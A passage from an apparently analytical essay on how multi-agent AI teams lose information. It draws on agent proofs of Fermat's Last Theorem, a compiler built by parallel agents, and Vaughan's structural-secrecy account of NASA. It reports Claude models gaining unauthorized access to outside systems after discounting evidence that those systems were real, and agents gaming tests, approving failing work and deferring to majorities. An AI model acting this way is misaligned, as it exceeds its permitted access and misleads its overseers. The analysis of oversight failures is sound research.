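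A different locking method fixed the delays but didn't change which work the agents chose. With no agent in charge, they made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems, much as the teams in *Aligning AI Teams* left safety problems to one another. Every Cursor agent could read the shared file, so a lack of information doesn't explain this. Cursor then separated planners, which explore the code and create tasks, from workers, which each finish one task without dealing with the rest.

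*Parallel Claude Agents Build Linux-Compiling C Compiler* summarizes an Anthropic project in which 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The team had no lead agent. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, then merged its changes with the other agents' work. The compiler came to 100,000 lines, took about 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

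The agents could work in parallel while there were many separate tests to fix. When they moved on to compiling Linux, which is effectively one enormous test, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. The project's builder solved this by having the harness compile a random selection of Linux's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled. Different selections led the agents to different bugs, so they could work in parallel again.

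Some faults appeared only when two particular files were tested together. The UT Austin slides show why an ordinary search misses these faults. It splits the suspect files into halves and tests each half, so if the two files land in different halves, both halves pass. The search then has to test combinations across the split. This repeats the voucher mistake, except that the builder had a trusted compiler for comparison and could keep testing until they found the pair.

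The agents also depended heavily on the tests. *Agent Team Harness Unlocks Autonomous Long-Running Development* advises builders to make tests nearly perfect, because agents will work toward whatever passes them.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, and less well as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Cursor's experience fits this. The compiler team is a partial exception, perhaps because its tests did much of what a lead would otherwise do.

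### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the proof checker Lean could verify. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995, so the agents had to spell out a known argument in full. The work took 11 days and the proof ran to 13 million lines, Anthropic reported in September.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University, adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that a Columbia group designed for this kind of mathematics.

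Prove2Me keeps every theorem statement in a shared graph. When an agent has to prove a statement P and sees that it would follow from two simpler ones, Q and R, it adds Q and R to the graph and proves that together they imply P. Other agents can then prove Q and R or split them further. The graph shows which statements are still open, so no agent has to remember how far the project has got.

An agent working on P needs to know exactly what Q states, but not how anyone will prove it. If its proof relies on a condition that Q doesn't include, Lean rejects the proof. An unstated assumption like the one behind the voucher mistake therefore produces an error straight away. This is probably the main reason the agents' partial views did so little harm.

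The agents also shared much background knowledge. The mathematician's blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026) identifies their route as a published exposition from 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning in which they recall results by Wiles and other mathematicians from memory. Agents working for a client could not recall the client's rule about its Leeds branch in this way, because no model learns such a rule in training.

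Prove2Me also worked for a smaller project. Agents using three personal Claude subscriptions and collaborating only through the platform took three days to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Anthropic expects that people could formalize other major results together on consumer subscriptions, given the right software around the agents.

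### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

Anthropic then tested whether a team could prove Fermat's Last Theorem again without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes this run, which had one lead and 999 helpers:

| | August run | November report |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
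| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of proof | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph | A general database and a code repository |
| Guidance during the run | Occasional priorities from people | Automatic reminders of the time left |
| Statements supplied at the start | The final theorem | The final theorem and 59 milestones |

The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. A helper could therefore learn what others had done without going through the lead. With 999 helpers, the lead would have been a severe bottleneck. Helpers had instructions to expect work from the lead and to ask it when a task was unclear.

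Each agent also had its own virtual machine. In earlier tests, teams of about 100 agents shared one machine, and the builders had to stop or restart more than half of those runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

The second run suggests that a special platform isn't essential once a team has exact statements, a checker and a shared record that every agent can query. It doesn't show that 1,000 agents with a plain database are better than dozens with Prove2Me, because the model was newer and the agents received the definitions used in the milestones and 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved. Choosing good intermediate statements is a large part of dividing the work, and the agents had 59 from the start. Martin calls the run a toy experiment.

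### What the proof checker did not settle

Lean can confirm a proof, but it doesn't flag a false statement that agents are trying to prove. In the August run, other agents usually reviewed each statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. These reviews sometimes missed errors. On the last day, a reviewer argued that one case of a lemma was fine and approved it, but another agent computed that case and found a counterexample. Later that day, a second agent objected to a different lemma, and the reviewer that had approved it found an invalid cancellation in its own reasoning. Lean would not have accepted a proof of either lemma, so the reviews prevented wasted work but weren't needed to keep the final proof sound.

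Lean also does not check plans. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take days, but another noticed that the lemma's proof needed a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth Ribet, which the project had estimated would take months.

On the Prove2Me platform, "Proved" meant only that a proof had passed a separate check against the statements directly below it in the graph. When a staff member asked in the team's chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized, a Claude agent replied that it was proved on the platform, pending an independent recheck. The agent had noted in its reasoning that a caveat was important to avoid overclaiming. The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and built them as a single project, which passed.

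A proof checker also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. This is fairly easy to check for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement takes one line, and a separate tool confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. Most of the intermediate results are harder to interpret. The agents proved several famous theorems only in the special cases they needed, and according to the project's documentation, none "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". A reader who saw only that the agents had proved "Ribet's theorem" could easily assume they had proved the general version.

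The agents' partial views did lower the quality of the code. About two weeks after the run, Claude assessed the finished proof and found that roughly two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeated one from another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Lean accepts both duplicated and shared lemmas, so the agents had little reason to look for an existing copy. A later update to Lean and Mathlib required individual repairs to 5,672 of the 29,511 main proof files.

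The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates one that made Lean 4.33.1 mark a bogus, very short proof of the theorem as checked. Anthropic had also run its own proof through a second checker, nanoda, which accepted every step. Other programmers wrote nanoda independently in a different language, so it is unlikely to share a bug with Lean's checker.

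Agents can also produce many correct results without getting closer to an answer. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public attempt to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. After about twenty hours, 117 agents had produced 457 lemmas that passed the proof checker Lean, but Maier sees no sign that they had come closer to settling the question. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, knew a route to the goal, so every lemma on it counted as progress.

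### Incidents

Few publicly known incidents clearly show information being lost between deployed agents. The PocketOS deletion involved two companies but only one agent. A second well-documented case concerns what a model was told about its surroundings in its instructions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

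Although this was not a failure between agents, it resembles one because a false statement about the task reached the model in the same way as any other instruction. Missing information only partly explains what happened. The models came across evidence that the systems were real, and Anthropic judged that they discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. A correct description of the network would have removed the false premise, but a model that took the evidence seriously could also have stopped without one.

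Anthropic had trouble finding all the cases, even though it had the traces. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts using AI agents and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, was found only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no other cases as serious.

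### How much builders' accounts can show

Few companies could repeat a search on that scale, and fewer would have a reason to publish the results. Builders choose which projects to write about, and teams that gave up on a design seldom describe it in as much detail as a success. Anthropic and Cursor both sell products that benefit if readers believe large teams of agents work. Their accounts can be persuasive. Willison (2025), a programmer who had been sceptical of multi-agent systems, wrote that Anthropic's description of its research system had changed that view.

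Builders' admissions of failure are more credible because they run against the builders' interest. Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent the duplicated searches or the failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem. Claims about what fixed a problem are weaker. Prove2Me gave the agents a shared graph, but it also sped up Lean and let agents search for existing results in plain English. Anthropic did not test these changes separately, so the graph may account for only part of the improvement.

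It is also hard to tell from these accounts how often information goes missing. They rarely give the number of runs, and a builder can count only the failures someone noticed. In the system described in *When Errors Become Narratives*, noticing a failure sometimes took months. Errors in proofs and compilers are unusually easy to notice, because a proof checker such as Lean or a test suite exposes many of them immediately. A team that writes market research or answers customers has no comparable check.

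In laboratory tests, by contrast, the designers know which fact each agent holds and can count how often it gets lost, but most of the teams have only two to seven members. Silo-Bench tested teams of up to 100, but with open-weight models that are now well behind the best. Stronger models may pass on more of the important information, but a team of 1,000 has far more places to lose a fact than a team of three, and no published experiment measures the net effect.

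The gap is especially wide for agents that serve different people. Paliskara and colleagues point to products that already let several people's agents add to one DoorDash order or work in the same Slack channel, but their evidence about such agents comes from simulated users.

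## Where does Vaughan's structural secrecy fit these systems, and where does it not?

In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after engineers at the company that built its booster rockets had advised against it. All seven crew members died. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan traces the decision to ordinary features of the organization. The booster specialists had gradually accepted a warning sign, pressure to keep flying discouraged them from stopping to investigate, and NASA's structure kept outsiders from noticing. Each feature has a possible counterpart in a multi-agent system, but some counterparts are much closer than others.

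### How damaged O-rings became acceptable

Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between sections of each booster. The design allowed for no damage to the rings, but some boosters came back with eroded ones. The engineers and managers in charge of the boosters first treated the damage as a heightened risk. Then they analysed it, found what looked like a local cause, fixed that, and concluded that the joint could tolerate the erosion. When boosters from a later flight came back with worse damage, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the *normalization of deviance*.

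The evidence looked weaker then than it does in hindsight. Most flights had no O-ring damage, and a clean flight often followed a bad one. In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights, and hot gas burned past one O-ring and reached its backup. Engineers realised they needed data on the effect of cold, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents. But they gave the work low priority because they thought such cold was unlikely to return.

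NASA had won funding for the shuttle by promising frequent flights for paying customers, which created *production pressure* on engineers as well as managers. In Vaughan's account, they did not knowingly trade safety for the schedule. Their doubts grew because they could see that the boosters worked but did not understand why. But concern about cost and schedule discouraged them from halting flights for lengthy tests, and following every procedure reassured them that the risk was acceptable.

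Vaughan expected to find misconduct, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. But the archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents showed that managers had followed NASA's rules.

### Why nobody outside the group stopped it

*Structural secrecy* is Vaughan's explanation for why people outside the booster group didn't intervene. In a large organization, division of labour, hierarchy and distance prevent people in one part from seeing what happens in another. Specialists use language that outsiders may misunderstand, and executive summaries leave things out. Rules that require reports to be widely distributed can make matters worse, because people receive more paper than they can read.

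NASA had tried to guard against this. Before each launch, the booster group had to defend its work in a series of reviews, where outsiders looked hard for flaws. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, so the reviewers relied on briefings and on the group's own analysis. They could challenge the group's argument, but they were unlikely to discover that one of its basic assumptions was wrong. NASA's safety offices were no better able to find such an error. In *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history volume, Vaughan writes that they depended on the organization they oversaw for money and authority, and could not run their own tests.

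The reviewers knew that O-rings had eroded, but the people who reported the erosion also told them it was acceptable, and the reviewers had no other source.

The same problems affected the conference call on the night before the launch. Forecasters predicted unprecedented cold, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, advised against launching below 53°F. The call linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida, without video. To finish before expensive launch preparations began at midnight, the engineers had divided up their charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA managers found errors in the charts that contradicted the engineers' case.

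Thiokol's staff then muted their line to confer, and their senior managers overruled the engineers. When they rejoined the call, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites had expected the launch to be stopped. Others on the call had relevant information but said nothing, out of deference or because they thought someone else was better qualified, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F.

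The data that could have stopped the launch already existed, but nobody on the call had compared temperature and O-ring damage across all the launches. After the accident, two investigators who weren't engineers made that comparison and found a clear correlation.

### What *Columbia* adds

In 2003 a second shuttle, *Columbia*, broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had struck shuttles for years, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that information became shorter and simpler as it moved up the hierarchy, and sometimes disappeared.

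One slide shows how this happened. Engineers had estimated the damage with a model calibrated on much smaller debris. The slide's title described the test data as indicating "conservatism", and only its last line gave the two volumes, 1,920 cubic inches for the foam and 3 for the test pieces. A manager had to read that far and divide the two numbers to learn that the foam was an estimated 640 times larger. Later analysis put the figure at 400. The 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the next level up.

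A more experienced team in California had also recently passed the analysis to a team in Houston, and this was the first flight the Houston team had analysed without the California engineers' guidance. Nobody asked those engineers for help, although they might have warned against using the model so far outside its tested range.

The *Columbia* accident supports the theory less strongly than it seems to, because the investigation board did not reach its conclusions independently of Vaughan. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) recounts that the board's chairman read her book on *Challenger* two weeks after the accident, and that she then joined the investigation and wrote a chapter of its report. Still, the book had predicted another accident.

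The board also looked at faults that NASA had not normalized. In the same period, NASA halted flights over damaged wiring and cracked metal parts, where the danger was obvious. NASA's structure therefore can't have blocked every warning, and it seems to have mattered most when the evidence was ambiguous.

### Does the theory excuse the managers?

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a review of Vaughan's book, Allinson (1998) objects that calling the launch a "mistake" hides the responsibility of the people who decided to launch. NASA had chosen the O-ring design that ranked lowest of four on engineering, its top officials had deliberately weakened the safety system, and nobody had told the crew about the engineers' warning. Senior managers later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known the engineers were resisting it, so a middle manager who went beyond the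 reporting rules could have prevented the deaths.

Vaughan holds people responsible and writes that punishment is appropriate, but punishment alone leaves the next person in the job with the same pressures and poor information. This position, which the board also took, is a good reply to the charge of excusing managers, since we can explain a decision without approving of it.

Allinson's evidence is harder to answer where it concerns the structure itself, because people chose some of that structure deliberately. This is even clearer in agent systems, where a builder chose or accepted any arrangement that gives a reviewer agent only the lead agent's brief to go on. No agent intended to hide the Leeds rule, but the builder is still responsible for a system in which the reviewer could not find it.

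### Comparing NASA with a team of agents

Vaughan's own method involves moving a theory from one setting to another. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan calls this analogical theorizing and describes it as comparing similar events across different social settings. Analogous things are alike in some respects but otherwise different, and Vaughan treats how closely they match as an empirical question.

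| Element | At NASA | In a multi-agent system | Fit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Divided work | Each group knew its own part of the shuttle | Each agent's context holds part of the task | Close |
| Condensed reports | Doubts disappeared on the way up | Handoffs and summaries weaken requirements | Close |
| Dependent checkers | Reviewers relied on the booster group's analysis | Many reviewers see only the brief and the finished work | Close, unless the reviewer can investigate for itself |
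| Too much information | Staff could not read every report | Models use facts less reliably in a long context | Partial |
| Deference | People kept quiet in front of superiors or experts | Agents often give way to a majority | Partial |
| Production pressure | Flight schedules and budgets | Instructions to finish, cost limits, rewards in training | Partial |
| Specialized language | Outsiders misread technical terms | Copies of one model know the same terms | Poor |
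| Normalization of deviance | Each accepted flaw became the new standard | Possible only if something carries earlier judgements forward | Depends on the system |

*Divided work* causes similar trouble at NASA and in multi-agent systems. In HiddenBench, groups with the facts split among them did far worse than single agents with all the facts. Agents are worse off in one way, because NASA's engineers could hear about a problem in casual conversation, while an ordinary subagent learns only what is in its context or what its tools can find.

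The missing security approval in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* is a closer match for *Challenger* than the Leeds example is. NASA's reviewers knew about the erosion but misjudged its importance, and the next agent was likewise told about the missing approval, but only as a formality. The reviewer in the Leeds example had never heard of the rule.

That study also shows how *condensed reports* weaken a warning, and that copying the original finding directly prevents this. NASA's managers had no equally easy remedy, because nobody could read the full engineering analysis for every part.

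*Dependent checkers* are common in agent systems because builders often have the lead agent write the reviewer's brief. The reviewer can then check the work against the brief but can't tell whether the brief is right, much as NASA's reviewers could test the booster group's argument but not its assumptions. Dependence can't explain why TeamBench's verifiers approved so much failing work, however. The verifiers had the full specification and test logs but often didn't examine them.

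The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted NASA with the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force using its own engineers and laboratories and has no responsibility for cost or schedule. The failure rate was 2.9% for the launches it checked and 14.6% for commercial ones. The two groups of launches may differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to independent checking. A comparable reviewer agent would get the specification directly from the client and run its own tests.

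*Production pressure* is a looser match because agents don't lose funding if they finish late. They do work under instructions and limits that can conflict with safety, such as the budget in the sepsis task from *Aligning AI Teams*. But single agents faced the same budget as the teams and still caught more cases on average, so the pressure alone can't explain the teams' results. That fits Vaughan's view that pressure causes harm in combination with other features of the organization.

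### Are agents too different from people?

The comparison could fail because agents have advantages, and one weakness, that NASA's staff did not.

Agents leave a full trace, so an investigator can read every message and tool call, including those from agents whose work nobody questioned at the time. Complete logs make failure attribution more accurate, but records can also go unused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had "a wealth of data" spread across databases that nobody could conveniently combine. Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed one because it left out a set of transcripts. A trace makes it easier to reconstruct a failure later, but it helps little during the run unless a person or program checks it.

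Builders can also give one agent everything that another has seen, which no manager can do with people. In Liu's text worlds, a new agent with the full record of earlier attempts did as well as one that had made every attempt itself. This is the best evidence that a partial view is often a design choice. Sharing the full record works less well when it is long or confusing, as when GPT-5.4 had to work out from a full history which facts still applied. Privacy rules and company boundaries can rule it out entirely.

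Unlike NASA's engineers, agents have no careers to protect, but HiddenBench's groups still left out decisive facts when they had nothing to gain from silence. This supports the idea that structure can cause the loss without any personal motive. The difference in careers also weakens the analogy less than it first seems to, because Vaughan attributes much of the silence on the conference call to people's views about who was entitled or qualified to speak.

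Agents can also behave deferentially even though they have no careers. Some models, including GPT-5.4, often accepted a wrong answer when Shehata and Li told them that colleagues had agreed on it. Models may learn this behaviour from human writing or from training that rewards agreement. This weakens Jeremy McEntire's claim that agent systems fail in the same ways as organizations even though every specifically human cause is absent, because agents may have learned some habits from people who fear their bosses.

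Builders can change an agent system and rerun it within an hour, whereas NASA did not fix its underlying problems in the 17 years between the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents. After *Challenger*, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. *NASA Cultures* reports that NASA created the office without that authority and that later budget cuts reduced the safety workforce again. In a team of agents, Srinivasan and colleagues could appoint a safety lead and measure the effect directly.

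Quick reruns are less informative when results vary by chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, more than half of the attempts to repeat a successful run failed, so one good run after a change is weak evidence that the change worked. Changes also don't always carry over to other models. Telling one agent in a HiddenBench group to dissent helped GPT-4.1 but badly hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash. A rerun also can't recall vouchers that have already been mailed. Speed is an advantage for builders who test before deployment and run enough trials.

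Vaughan's concept fits less well when agents are built on one model, because they tend to share blind spots. At NASA, engineers, managers and safety staff had different training and responsibilities, which could produce disagreement. In Song's tests, the errors found by two sessions of the same model overlapped more than those found by sessions of different models, so a second reviewer using the same model added less.

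The contrast with NASA is only partial, because models from different companies also share many errors, and NASA's specialists came to share a false belief about the O-rings. But the specialists acquired that belief by working together and reading the same analyses, whereas copies of a model can share an error before they exchange any messages. Structural secrecy doesn't explain that kind of error, and better communication won't remove it.

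### Can agents normalize deviance?

The booster group accepted more damage over time because it remembered its earlier decisions. An agent that starts each job with an empty context has no such history, so it may ignore a warning every time, but it doesn't become more tolerant of it from one job to the next. Wang and colleagues found 19 failed runs in which an agent acknowledged contrary evidence and carried on. This resembles the outcome of normalization, but each case happened within a single run, with no series of past successes to make the evidence seem harmless.

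Stored memories can supply the missing history. Suppose the chain of shops exports its customer list every month, and the program warns that 12 customers have no branch code. An agent investigates, finds that they are test accounts, and writes in the shared memory that missing branch codes are harmless. The warning covers 40 customers the next month and 90 the month after. Each new agent reads the note, sees that earlier exports went well, and adds that the higher number is normal too. Then someone deletes the Leeds branch from the database, which leaves its customers without a branch code. The filter for Leeds customers no longer matches them, and the warning now covers several thousand people. An agent that trusts the notes will send their details to the mailing firm.

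The first note was correct, but it recorded a conclusion without the reason for it, so later agents couldn't tell when it had stopped applying. If the first agent had written "these 12 are test accounts", the next would have had a reason to check the other 28. Liu's chains had a similar weakness. Facts recorded correctly in one note usually appeared in the next, but agents tended to leave out observations they could not yet explain.

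No experiment described so far shows agents becoming steadily more tolerant of a warning in this way, so it remains a plausible risk. The people who run the agents could normalize a warning more directly, for example by dismissing a reviewer agent's alarms unread after daily false alarms, or by rewriting its instructions so that it stops raising them. In TeamBench's sessions with human participants, people paired with agents often slipped into approving work quickly. Training might also make ignoring warnings a habit, if developers reward runs in which an agent ignored a warning and still finished successfully.

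*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, September 2026) applies Vaughan's ideas to the companies that build AI. In their account, competition creates production pressure, and each model released without a disaster makes the next release seem safer. Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives work in separate parts of a company, so a researcher's concern may never affect the decision to release a model. The partial views in this account belong to employees, not to the models they build.

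Barkett and colleagues draw on *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. As they acknowledge, such cases show how these processes work but not how often they end in failure. Their argument doesn't depend on agents normalizing anything, and agents could lose facts in handoffs even at a company with an excellent safety culture. The argument does apply to information loss between agents when a company takes months without apparent trouble as proof that its agents are passing on what they should.

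### How to test the analogy

There is a simpler explanation for many of these failures, which is that the models are weak at the tasks. A weak model might omit a rule, misread a report or approve bad work under any arrangement. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| What a researcher changes | Prediction if structure is the cause | Prediction if the models are weak |
| :- | :- | :- |
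| One agent gets all the facts | Most of the failures disappear | The agent still fails about as often |
| Stronger models work under the same division | Failures remain wherever the deciding agent can't get the fact | Failures fall as the models improve |
| The boundary between two agents' jobs moves | The errors move with it | The same parts of the task stay difficult |
| The reviewer gets its own access to the evidence | Review improves, even with the same model | Review improves only with a better model |

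Existing results support each explanation in part. HiddenBench favours the structural explanation, because the same models did far better when one agent had all the facts. Silo-Bench is less clear, because GPT-OSS-120B teams never succeeded on its hard tasks for 50 agents, but a single agent with all the data usually failed too. CooperBench gives some support to the weak-model explanation. The gap between single agents and pairs shrank from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, although the newer pairs could also fetch each other's code. TeamBench's careless verifiers also give the weak-model explanation some support.

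Most evidence for the structural explanation would also fit theories unrelated to Vaughan's. Heng's theorem, for instance, predicts that agents will fail when they lack a fact they need, without any account of hierarchy or gradual acceptance. Testing the analogy therefore requires evidence more specific to Vaughan's account.

Structural secrecy may help predict which information these systems lose first. At NASA, the fact that O-rings had eroded reached the top, but the doubts about it did not. A researcher could plant findings that each contain a fact and a reservation, pass them through several layers of agents, and count how many facts and reservations survive. If the analogy holds, the reservations should disappear sooner, even when they are as short and clear as the facts. If information were simply lost at random, there would be no reason to expect that difference.

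A more demanding test would look for gradual acceptance. A series of agents could handle 50 monthly exports in which the number of missing branch codes rises slowly, and the missing codes do no harm until near the end. Some agents would read their predecessors' conclusions, others would read only the past counts, and the rest would see no history. If agents can normalize deviance as NASA's engineers did, those that read the conclusions should accept numbers that the others would investigate. Vaughan argues that the booster damage would have alarmed engineers if it had appeared all at once, so these agents should also react more strongly to a sudden jump than to a slow rise to the same number. If the models are just bad at judging warnings, reading the conclusions should make little difference.

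The researcher would also need a series in which the missing codes stay harmless throughout. In that series, agents would be right to learn to ignore the warning, and investigating it every month would waste effort.
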